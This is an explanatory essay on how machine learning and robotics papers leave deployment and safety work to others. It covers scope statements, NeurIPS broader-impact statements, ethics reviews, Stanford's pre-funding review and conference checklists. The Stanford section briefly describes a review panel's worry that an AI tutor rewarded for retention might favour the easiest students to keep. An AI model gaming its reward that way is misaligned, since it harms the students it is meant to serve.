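# How machine learning and robotics papers set deployment aside, and who picks up the safety work

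## What a research paper leaves out, and the steps between publication and use

Research papers in machine learning and robotics report what a method did under conditions that its authors chose, such as a dataset, a simulator or one laboratory robot. They usually spend only a sentence or two on what would happen elsewhere. A scope statement is any sentence in a paper or its code in which authors say what their work does not cover. In these fields it often concerns deployment (use of a system outside the study that produced it, on people or property that the study did not cover) or misuse (harmful use that the authors did not intend). Some of the work set aside this way is safety-critical, meaning that without it, use could injure or wrong people. Another group sometimes does this work years later, but some of it is never done.

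A single sentence in a paper can set aside a lot of work, as an invented example shows. A university group trains a policy, the learned program that turns camera images into arm movements, to lift metal parts out of a tray and pass them to a person at the next bench. The group trains it entirely in a simulator, then tests it on one real arm, with a table standing in for the person. It succeeds in 35 of 40 trials. The paper's last paragraph reads, "We leave operation alongside people to future work." Nothing in the paper is false or careless, but a reader could still think the arm is nearly ready for a workshop.

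### From the simulator to the workbench

Some real papers closely resemble the invented one. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation ran on two real Franka Panda arms, a common laboratory model, and succeeded in 21 of 24 trials. The authors call this "a feasibility study", which is fair, because the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 69% and 96% (a 95% Wilson interval).

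Transfer means making a result from one setting hold in another. Simulated images and physics differ from the real ones, and *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) names these differences as a frequent cause of failure. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, but all five did worse on the real arm. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly and still underestimate how often they will fail, which is what a person standing beside the arm needs to know.

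The next step is integration, which means building the arm into a workplace with its tools, other machines and people. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses manufacturers, and Part 2 addresses system integrators, the firms that assemble working robot cells, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. The scope text of Part 1, which the reseller Genorma reproduces in *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), treats the robot as "an incomplete machine". A policy from a paper is only one piece of the software for that incomplete machine. Part 2 covers everything from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal, according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute.

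*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this work. The team, from the South Korean robotics company Neuromeka, put a two-armed robot on a live production line for electric motors, where it inserted and soldered cables with no fence between it and the workers. Development and on-site integration took more than a year. The team kept a conventional scheduler and pre-programmed motions for the predictable steps and used learned control only where parts varied. They also put a force sensor under the motor, because the cameras could not reliably show when a cable had jammed.

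Neuromeka's field test lasted 5 hours and 10 minutes. The robot finished 108 motors, which took 324 insertions and solderings, and failed twice. Both times, the robot's own check had registered success too early, and a worker found the loose cable during routine inspection. At the success rate of the feasibility study above, 324 attempts would produce about 40 failures, but the tasks differ, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The test was also only a single run in the company's own factory.

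Somebody also has to write down beforehand what could go wrong. For mobile robots on construction sites, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, rate each hazard on four scales:

$$\text{RISK} = \{\langle G, F, O, P \rangle\}$$

Here $G$ is the severity of the possible injury, $F$ is how often and how long people are exposed, $O$ is the probability that the event occurs, and $P$ is the possibility of avoiding or limiting the damage. A flow chart combines the four values into one index. If the index is too high, the team adds a protective measure and repeats the whole assessment, because the measure can create new hazards.

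Cutting the power is often an acceptable way to stop an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid robot "cannot simply cut power" because it may fall. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which makes this point, proposes a monitor that continuously estimates whether the robot could stop safely from its present state, and triggers the stop while it still can. The monitor learns from simulated examples because collecting failures on real hardware is too dangerous, so it also faces the problem of transferring from simulation to a real robot. Neuromeka's arms stop when a neural network detects an object in the zone around the work, and slow to 70% of normal speed when something enters a strip of 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table.

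Monitoring means watching for failures as long as the system is in use, with somebody or something able to respond. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that "an alert alone does not establish safety". The robot also needs a safe fallback when the alarm sounds, and, as the two loose cables show, it may not detect that anything is wrong.

That leaves barriers to misuse. Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as a worker reaching into the cell to clear a jam. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of Part 1 adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. But Part 1 does not apply to law enforcement, military, medical or household robots. A paper's downstream users (everyone who uses its method, code, data or model after publication) can include people who build any of these robots, and they can get the code without going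 through an integrator.

### Where authors set the steps aside

The least conspicuous way for a paper to set deployment aside is to state an assumption. Kim and colleagues write that their system "assumes that automation processes can be decomposed into well-defined subtasks". Readers with messier jobs can infer that the success rate may not carry over, but the assumption doesn't oblige anyone to check.

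The same paper contains a much plainer scope statement about the network that slows and stops the arms: "Formal certification is beyond the scope of this work". The authors say certification would require more rigorous validation against industrial safety standards, but they don't say who should do that validation. Workers were already loading parts beside the arms.

Many papers gather such admissions in a limitations section, which lists weaknesses, assumptions and failures. ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences, made one mandatory from late 2022. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections from 2020 to 2025, using a language model to label each passage and people to revise the categories. Limits of scope, such as "our findings may not generalize to larger models", appeared in about 30% of the sections in 2020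 and in more than 65% by 2025. The mandate or the arrival of large language models around the same time may have contributed to the rise, but the study cannot separate the two. Statements of limited scope warn readers but leave any testing to those who choose to do it.

Papers often follow a limitation with a future-work statement, which names something that remains to be done. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that when a limitation was followed by a different kind of content, that content was future work in 40.2% of cases, compared with 32.8% when they shuffled the order at random. They call this pattern a "soft landing", a term that also covers excuses for why the limitation was unavoidable. Some sections present the limitation only as a proposal for later work, so readers have to infer what the authors did not do.

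*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* promises that "a more extensive evaluation will be conducted" in the full paper, on more tasks, robots and scenes, and readers can hold its authors to that. Kim and colleagues don't assign the work to anyone when they write that reliable learning from less data in less structured settings "remains an important direction for future work".

Some conferences require or encourage an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible consequences for society. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, authors submit a checklist of yes, no or not-applicable questions with the paper. One question is whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a study of language model internals, answers, "We do not believe that there are direct societal impacts". *What Survival Benchmarks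 Don't Tell You* (2026) uses the space for a justification to describe its benchmark analysis and mentions no consequences. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), on training AI research agents, refers the reader to an appendix on misuse and mitigation. Even an honest and thorough answer can leave the steps between publication and use unassigned.

The USENIX Security conference now requires authors submitting for 2026 to analyse whom the research and its publication may affect, or to justify another approach. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) try this analysis on their own earlier work, including a tool that finds flaws in the network software of embedded devices. They list affected people ranging from the software's maintainers to attackers who could turn the tool on other products. But they warn that harm may pass through researchers,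 developers, deployers and adversaries "with no clear line of causality or control".

The last place is outside the paper, in a research-only label. This is a notice in a licence, model description or code repository (often in the README, the file a visitor sees first) saying that the release is meant for research. It is intended for people who download the code, who may never open the paper. A licence condition can bind them legally, while a line in a README usually only informs them. In both cases the authors leave the remaining steps to the user, who may not be able to carry them out.

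### Why authors cannot cover everything

Papers have to leave some things out. Conference papers have page limits, and deployment takes many pages to describe. Kim and colleagues put the full history of their year of integration in a supplementary note. Peer review also favors a narrow scope. Reviewers of the invented paper can judge from the experiment whether a policy from a simulator works on a real arm. They have no workshop to inspect, and a paper that also covered guarding and staff training would need reviewers from several professions.

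The strongest reason for leaving out deployment applies to general methods. The risk assessment that Belzile and colleagues propose starts from the ground surface, the free space, the visibility and the experience that an operator needs. None of these facts exists yet for a new training algorithm, so its developers could not complete the assessment. The NeurIPS checklist states that many papers are expected to be foundational and "not tied to particular applications, let alone deployments", but that authors should point out any direct path to a negative application.

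That reason applies to only some of what the invented paper leaves out. The researchers chose an arm, a task and a person at the next bench, so they could have counted collisions, measured contact forces and tested whether the arm stops on command without knowing any particular workshop. People disagree about whether it is sensible to leave the rest to specialists, but omitting tests that take an afternoon is different from omitting work that requires a deployment site.

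### An early complaint and a later count

The complaint that machine learning research stops too soon is old. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) divided a research programme into three stages. The first is framing the problem, collecting data and choosing features. The second is selecting or developing an algorithm and running experiments. The third is interpreting the results, taking them to the people who had the problem and persuading them to adopt the technique. Wagstaff argued that only the second stage counted as publishable, because reviewers tended to accept little besides new algorithms and theoretical analyses as contributions. Of 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 148 included experiments, but only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from.

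Wagstaff was concerned more with usefulness than with safety. The third stage ends with adoption, which is when monitoring would begin. But Wagstaff lists risk among the obstacles to adoption, and asks who is to blame for a machine's errors and who will maintain the machine. The essay also includes a counterexample to Wagstaff's complaint. A group that had built a detector of oxygen deprivation in unborn babies went on to clinical trials after publishing.

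Ten years later, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, quantified what influential papers said about the world outside research. They selected the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 because they considered such papers to both reflect and shape what the field values. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a societal need and how much it discussed possible harm. Two people graded 40% of the papers independently, with substantial agreement (weighted kappa of 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement).

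| What the paper did | Societal need | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention it | 68% | 98% |
| Mentioned it without developing the point | 17% | 1% |
| Gave some justification or discussion | 11% | 1% |
| Treated it rigorously or added to understanding | 4% | 0% |

The 98 papers that did not discuss harm included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video. None gave a reason for the omission. The sample consists of famous papers, so it isn't evidence about ordinary ones, and the annotators would have missed any discussion in an appendix. The sample is also dated, because all 100 papers came out before NeurIPS first asked for impact statements in 2020.

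Newer and much larger counts use looser measures. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) used a language model to search about 50,000 robotics papers from 2015 to early 2026 for any mention of social, ecological or sustainability impact. Fewer than 7.5% mentioned it, even superficially, and the share stayed flat throughout. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, examined about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and classified 12% of the main research questions as societal. The amount of societal content in the papers rose and fell over those years without a clear trend.

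Counting how often papers mention harm cannot show whether anyone later did the steps they left out. Careful field trials may have followed a paper that says nothing about harm, and a long impact statement does not mean that any took place. Finding out requires following individual papers after publication and asking the same questions about each: what did the authors set aside, where did they say so, who did the work later, and what prompted them to do it?

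## The 2020 NeurIPS requirement to state broader impacts

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement of its possible consequences for society. The conference dropped the requirement a year later. The statements are public and share a heading, so researchers could collect and count them. This is much harder to do with scope statements, which are scattered through assumptions and closing paragraphs.

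### A proposal to use the power of reviewers

A forerunner of the requirement was *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared as a blog post in March 2018 and which NeurIPS later recommended to its authors as guidance. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues argued that computing researchers habitually described the benefits of their work and left out the harm. They compared this to medical researchers writing about a treatment's benefits but not its side effects.

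The group proposed using the existing peer review process. Reviewers would require papers and grant proposals to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and authors would have to support their claims with citations. As a first test of what counts as reasonable, the group suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage.

If a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, its authors would first describe the technology, policy or further research that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. This description is in effect a future-work statement for other researchers, practitioners and policymakers, none of whom has to act on it. The group thought that papers that still looked harmful on balance should be published anyway, but that a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or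 tenure.

Under the proposal, reviewers could reject papers for misrepresenting their impact. In one of its examples, they would reject a paper that predicts illness from people's behaviour on social media but ignores how tracking them could affect their privacy or insurance. Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to respond with boilerplate, stock statements used for many papers in the same area. They discouraged this, but argued that it would still be better than a literature that almost never considered harm.

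### What NeurIPS asked for

The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required a statement on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

In a list of answers for authors, NeurIPS (2020) allowed those whose work was "very theoretical", or so general that they foresaw no particular application, to write that a discussion of broader impacts was not applicable. The organisers supplied a sentence for theorists to use. This exception treated theoretical and general work alike, but a general training method may go straight into use in more applications than its authors could list, whereas a theorem may be many steps away from any use.

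The organisers also gave reviewers much less power than Hecht and colleagues had wanted. Reviewers had to check whether a statement was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, even if the statement was nearly empty. Separately, the organisers warned in the call that NeurIPS might reject a submission for ethical reasons, whatever its scientific quality.

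The conference also ran an ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. Only 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these papers and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise them.

### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from the paper introducing GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

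To find out how many authors had opted out, the team assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was a real attempt, then read the 361 shorter ones and sorted them by hand. They labelled 185 as opt-outs, which is 10% of all papers. Of the short statements, 74 were ambiguous, for example because the authors wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating, and the team counted 45 of these as opt-outs. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would lower the rate to about 7%, and counting all of them would raise it to about 11%. The 60-word cutoff also misses authors who wrote more than that to explain why they had nothing to discuss.

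Opting out depended heavily on the field, as these four of the ten subject areas show:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theory papers included some discussion of broader impacts, although many could have used the exemption. Ashurst and colleagues read this as a sign that the requirement prompted reflection. Authors may also have wanted to look cooperative while reviewers were judging their papers.

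The team then compared how readily authors wrote about harms and benefits by counting synonyms of four words, taken from the lexical database WordNet, and leaving out negated uses. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. For "strength" and "limitation" the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. The favourable terms were more common in both pairs, but the team calls the counts a crude proxy. They miss the mention of a use in hospitals, which the author probably means as a benefit, and they give a stock phrase about "negative consequences" as much weight as a careful analysis of a negative consequence.

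Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of 300 broader impact statements by theme. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability each appeared in 10%, and effects on jobs in 6%. Some authors left out negative consequences or denied that there were any, and others mentioned them only briefly. Some wrote about effects on their own technical field, which the organisers had not asked for. The researchers also examined what authors recommended for reducing harm and whom those authors made responsible for it. A follow-up study a year later counted this in more detail.

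### How long they spent on it, and why the rule went

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers through email lists, Slack channels and social media. They received 50 responses, 74% of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The large majority of those submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors.

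More than three quarters of the submitters Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed believed the statement did not affect the decision on their paper. Some called it a bureaucratic constraint, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think through the broader impacts of their work. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of statements.

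Only about 37 submitters answered the survey, in a year with more than 9,000 submissions, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Still, respondents reported spending little time on their statements, which is consistent with the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found and with the incentives, since a better statement would not get a paper accepted.

The chairs of the 2021 conference reviewed the rule using an author survey, a workshop and discussions with researchers. They concluded that authors wanted "more guidance around how to perform machine learning research responsibly" and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They replaced the compulsory section with the checklist. Authors got one extra page for the new material but could use it for other content. The chairs cited feedback from authors, so Ashurst and colleagues suspect that hostility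 to the requirement contributed to the decision.

### After the statement became optional

When NeurIPS encouraged but did not require a discussion of negative impacts, most authors left it out. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%. They read 12 of the remaining 1,566 papers to check for misses and found none. With so small a sample, the miss rate could still be as high as about 22% (a one-sided 95% bound). The true share could therefore be close to half, still far below the 90% who wrote something in 2020.

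The team read a random sample of 231 of these statements, looking for agency, meaning that authors seem to believe they have some control over identifying or reducing harm, and responsibility, meaning that they take on that task. Many showed neither. In 14% of statements, authors wrote about malicious users, often in a way that made the harm sound inevitable. In 18%, they named settings or uses for which the method was unsuitable, such as images with a different kind of noise from the one it assumes.

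Other authors passed the work to someone in particular. Some told practitioners to take care when applying the method, usually without explaining what that involved. Others wrote that their paper shared its problems with a whole subfield. In one clustering paper, the authors acknowledged general concerns about fairness and privacy but expected to add nothing "beyond what is already known". That may well be true of each paper in the subfield, but then no paper ever has to deal with the problem. A third group left the matter to future work.

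Only 26 of the 231 statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five described one that the authors had put into practice. One of those five described the authors' own algorithm, which reduced the computing needed to train large models. The sample leaves out authors who wrote no statement, so it probably overrepresents people who care about the subject. But authors may have built safeguards and described them elsewhere in the paper, where this analysis would not count them.

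Ethics reviewers had more influence than the form. In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 of them from many disciplines and intended the process to do more than filter out unethical papers. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing something in six. In about half, they asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in 27% they asked for steps to reduce harm.

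Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One group agreed to replace a dataset that the reviewer considered ethically questionable. Another promised to discuss uses of its work in surveillance and social robotics. In 12 replies, authors defended their work by narrowing its scope. One of these groups, prompted by the review, wrote for the first time that it actively did not want its model used in production.

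These replies are promises, and NeurIPS checked them before final acceptance only for the few papers it had accepted conditionally. The public reviews also cover every accepted paper that went through the process but leave out 215 rejected ones, whose authors may have been less willing to change anything. The experiments were finished by the time an ethics reviewer wrote, so authors could still replace a dataset, but it was too late to rethink the research question.

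### Asking before the money is released

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review asks researchers about broader impacts before they receive funding. It began in 2020 with projects seeking grants from a large AI institute on campus, which does not release the money until the researchers have completed the review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. The review fills a gap left by institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects at American universities. Under federal rules, those boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and many AI projects never come before them.

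Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. In the first part, they describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the wider world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and translate them into design decisions in their project. The organisers made the second part explicit because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely.

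After the usual review for scientific merit, at least two panel members from different disciplines read each proposal that the institute wants to fund. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and decides which teams must respond before it recommends funding. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

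In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. They suggested specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases, by the team's count.

One of the large projects concerned AI tutoring systems. The panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutor to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the tutor for use with a teacher in the room, testing it with diverse groups and working with experts in educational equity.

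The review of a project on sensing stress at work had a weaker result. The panel asked how the design would protect employees from oppressive employers or governments, and the team answered mainly with plans for protecting its own data. The team eventually promised to explain the design's privacy features in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although the review was designed to improve on statements in papers.

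Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% of the responses indicated that the process had influenced the project's design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four could name a concrete change, including one whose team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six expected the process to influence later decisions. Five saw no effect on their design, and one thought there might have been an effect if the data had not already been collected by the grant stage.

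Bernstein and colleagues evaluated a review process they had designed themselves, although outside researchers conducted the interviews. They had no measurements from before the review, and a few participants had chosen this grant programme because of it. They were still arranging for researchers to report annually on whether their projects had changed, so the first-year results show only what teams promised to do. Still, a team that has not yet collected its data can change the study in response to criticism, which almost no NeurIPS author could do.

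### Whether the statements failed

If the NeurIPS requirement was meant to get authors to carry out safety-critical steps themselves, there is little sign in these studies that it worked. Most statements were short, the surveyed authors wrote them quickly, and most authors stopped writing them once they were optional. The 2021 statements also mention very few safeguards that anyone had built.

In their 2018 proposal, Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to reject papers that misrepresented their impact. NeurIPS ruled that out, and most of the surveyed submitters believed that nobody took the statements into account. Poor statements written under those conditions are weak evidence of what authors would write if acceptance depended on them. A rejection rule might produce better analysis, or just longer and more defensive boilerplate.

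The requirement was also tried for only one year. Authors in 2020 had few examples and little official guidance, and some confused the impact statement with the sections of grant applications that advertise a project's benefits. Authors the following year would have had nearly 1,900 examples to learn from. Some would have copied them, as one survey respondent predicted, and others would have done better. Ashurst and colleagues decline to judge the potential of such requirements from a single year, which seems right.

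The weaker prediction from 2018, that even boilerplate statements would be better than none, holds up fairly well. Almost none of the influential earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues examined mentioned possible harm. In 2020, 80% of broader impact statements contained at least one synonym of "negative". These measures are very different, and a statement can include one such word without saying much about harm, but the counting methods alone can't explain so large a gap.

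Some authors did far more than NeurIPS asked. The GPT-3 paper's statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use at length, and the paper listed people whose main contribution was this analysis. OpenAI could assign staff to the task, which few university groups can do. The statement is therefore better evidence that the format allowed serious work than that ordinary authors would have produced it.

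None of these studies shows whether the requirement changed any research. They measure what authors wrote, how long they spent writing it and what they thought of the exercise. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on later research is unknown. Finding out would require comparing the 2020 authors' next projects with those of similar researchers who never wrote a statement, or at least tracing what happened to the safeguards that authors proposed. Liu and colleagues found 26 such proposals in their 2021 sample but did not check whether anyone carried them out.

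## Conference checklists and ready-made impact sentences

NeurIPS still uses the checklist that replaced its broader impact statements in 2021, and other conferences have copied much of it. NeurIPS (2021) wrote the checklist with input from dozens of researchers and took some wording from existing checklists and guidelines. A checklist requires less writing than a statement, and its answers are easier to count. The 2026 version has 16 questions, two of which concern harm after publication.

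### The NeurIPS question and the "direct path" to harm

Question 10 in the NeurIPS template for 2026 papers covers positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and justify the answer in one or two sentences. N/A means that the work has no societal impact, and the organisers ask authors who choose it to explain why that is true.

Foundational papers need to mention a negative application only if there is a "direct path" to it, and the organisers give one example that meets this test and one that doesn't. A paper that improves generative models could mention deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, but a paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it would help people train deepfake generators faster. The test depends on how specific a contribution is rather than how much harm might follow. A much faster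 training algorithm could lead to more deepfakes than a slightly better generator, but its authors would have little to say about deepfakes in particular.

The guidelines also ask authors to consider harm from a system that works correctly, from wrong results in its intended use, and from misuse. The invented paper about a robot arm that passes parts to a person should therefore cover collisions. But one sentence about collisions would be enough for a truthful Yes, because the question is only whether the paper discusses harm. The researchers would not have to test whether the arm stops on command, and discussing ways to reduce the harm is optional.

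Question 11 comes closer to a safety-critical step because it concerns something the authors did. It asks whether the paper describes safeguards, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters, for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The organisers add that many papers do not need such safeguards and ask the others for a good-faith effort. A robot policy that could injure someone by accident would usually fall outside this question.

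NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, but according to the template, a No or N/A answer in general "is not grounds for rejection". The organisers do warn that reviewers will look unfavourably on a No to the questions of whether the paper's claims match its results and whether others could reproduce its experiments. They give no such warning about the questions on societal impact and safeguards.

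There is a good argument for this leniency. If answering No could get a paper rejected, authors would have a reason to answer Yes whatever the paper contained. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm.

The NeurIPS programme chairs can still reject a paper under the code of ethics in extreme cases, though ethics reviewers only comment on flagged papers. The code also goes further than the checklist by stating that researchers whose work could cause serious real-world accidents should "take concrete steps to recommend or implement" protection. Authors can satisfy this with a recommendation and leave the protection itself to someone else.

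The 2026 wording of question 10 differs between the NeurIPS website and the template. An April 2026 copy of the website's guidelines has a weaker version, which begins "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", covers only negative impacts, and makes the justification optional. Authors who follow the website could decide that harm is outside their scope and leave out both the discussion and the justification. The template, which is the form authors fill in, calls for both.

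### ICML's ready-made sentence

For its 2026 conference, ICML instead requires an impact statement in a separate section, much like the 2020 NeurIPS statement. If the consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, authors can copy a ready-made text "verbatim". It says that the work aims to advance the field and has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

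Theorists who wrote "not applicable", as NeurIPS allowed in 2020, were at least making a claim about their own paper. Authors who use ICML's ready-made text acknowledge that their work has many consequences but name none, and the same wording would fit both a proof about optimisation and a face recognition system.

ICML warns that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review, so it encourages authors to consider whether their work needs more discussion. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can only comment, and the programme chairs reject papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases. Using the ready-made sentence therefore carries little risk unless the paper has an ethical problem that a reviewer is likely to notice.

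Nobody appears to have published a count of the ICML papers that use the sentence. Counting would be easy, since authors may copy it word for word. From 2026, ICML also publishes the originally submitted version of every accepted paper with its reviews, so researchers could check whether any authors replaced the sentence after a reviewer objected.

Jessica Hullman criticised the ready-made sentence in a 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. Hullman, who had studied the NeurIPS statements with Nanayakkara, found it slightly amusing because it sounded like what authors would think without any requirement: that their work is hugely important to society and they have no room to say how.

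Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section and cite existing critical work there. Machine learning researchers have little incentive to be frank about harm and little training in analysing it. They do not know how reviewers judge an impact statement, but they know what happens when they fail to cite a relevant paper. Authors often write the related-work section early, when they could still change the project, although Hullman doubted that this would often matter.

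Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that impact requirements assume authors are uniquely placed to comment on harm before deployment. Hullman partly agreed, but thought it contradictory to say that these consequences take careful thought and also expect people who have never considered them to describe them well. The contradiction is real for effects on society but weaker for a system's own failures, because its authors have usually seen more of them than any critic has.

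One commenter on the post predicted that authors would grab any critical paper they could find before the deadline, and that critics would compete to write the one everybody cites. They suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement, then checking a year later whether those papers had worse effects. Hullman replied that the post was meant only to improve a requirement that was probably here to stay, not to defend it. The experiment would provide far better evidence than any count of statements, but a year may be too short for a paper's effects to appear.

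ICML also limits how far authors must look for harm. Under its 2026 guidelines, *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with a paper's methods, application or data, but they need not comprehensively address the risks of general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". The 2025 guidelines, *Publication Ethics*, contain the same allowance.

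Read strictly, the allowance covers only uses that authors could not reasonably foresee, and it excuses them only from discussing those uses comprehensively. Developers of a general method for tracking people in video can foresee its use in surveillance, so the allowance would not cover that use. Copying the ready-made sentence is easier because authors do not have to explain whether a harmful use was foreseeable.

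### What EMNLP authors answered

The best count of checklist answers comes from language-processing research. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several conferences share, uses a form based largely on the NeurIPS checklist. All authors must answer "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In 2025 one of these conferences, EMNLP, published the completed forms for its accepted papers.

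Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of these forms, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion track for papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive evaluation. They used software and a language model to extract 73,922 answers and their justifications, then checked 2,911 items by hand and found three errors.

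Jinnath and Zhao's main finding is that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. This figure combines No and N/A answers, and they do not give the split. They do report 223 justifications for No answers on the risk question. If these cover every No, then No accounts for about 12% of main-track papers and N/A for about 41%. N/A would then make up more than three quarters of what they call dismissal.

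Whether N/A is a dismissal depends on the paper. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. Someone who studies the mathematics of grammar could answer N/A in good faith. But the guidance defines risk broadly, including the environmental harm of training large models and the neglect of some languages. An author who releases a new model can rarely claim that none of these risks apply.

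The form also makes N/A the easiest answer. According to Jinnath and Zhao, authors who answer Yes must cite a section of the paper and those who answer No must explain why, but N/A needs no justification. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published forms how many N/A answers were reasonable.

An author can also answer No while accepting that risks exist, because the question is only whether the paper discusses them. Jinnath and Zhao treat a No as a claim that the work carries no risks, which goes further than the answer does. Some authors who answered Yes cited a section that covered only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao did not count these cases, so the 53% could overestimate or underestimate the share of authors who ignored the risks.

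Across all questions, Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the main track's justifications for No answers inadequate because they were empty or had no more than ten words. The rate for Findings was almost the same, at 44.6%. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a crude measure. For example, "We release no data or models" fully answers a question about licences, but it would count as inadequate.

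Empty justifications are better evidence of carelessness. Authors who answered No to the risk question left the justification empty 17.1% of the time, the highest rate for any question. That is about 38 papers, or 2% of the main track. When authors answered No to a question about describing their use of AI assistants, the rate was only 3.1%.

Jinnath and Zhao also looked for contradictory answers, such as a No to using or creating any data, code or models, followed by a Yes to documenting them. They found at least one contradiction in 281 main-track papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings papers. The abstract gives a rate of 6% for all checklists, but the higher figures from the body are the ones to use because its counts support the main-track rate. None of the contradictions involves the risk question, because they can only arise where one question depends on another. They suggest that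 many authors filled in the form hastily, which is a reason to be cautious about the other answers too.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form reject empty justifications, disable questions that no longer apply, and set a minimum word count. These changes would remove the contradictions and the blanks, but a minimum word count would also encourage padding. None of the three would affect the roughly 41% who answered N/A unless that answer also needed a justification.

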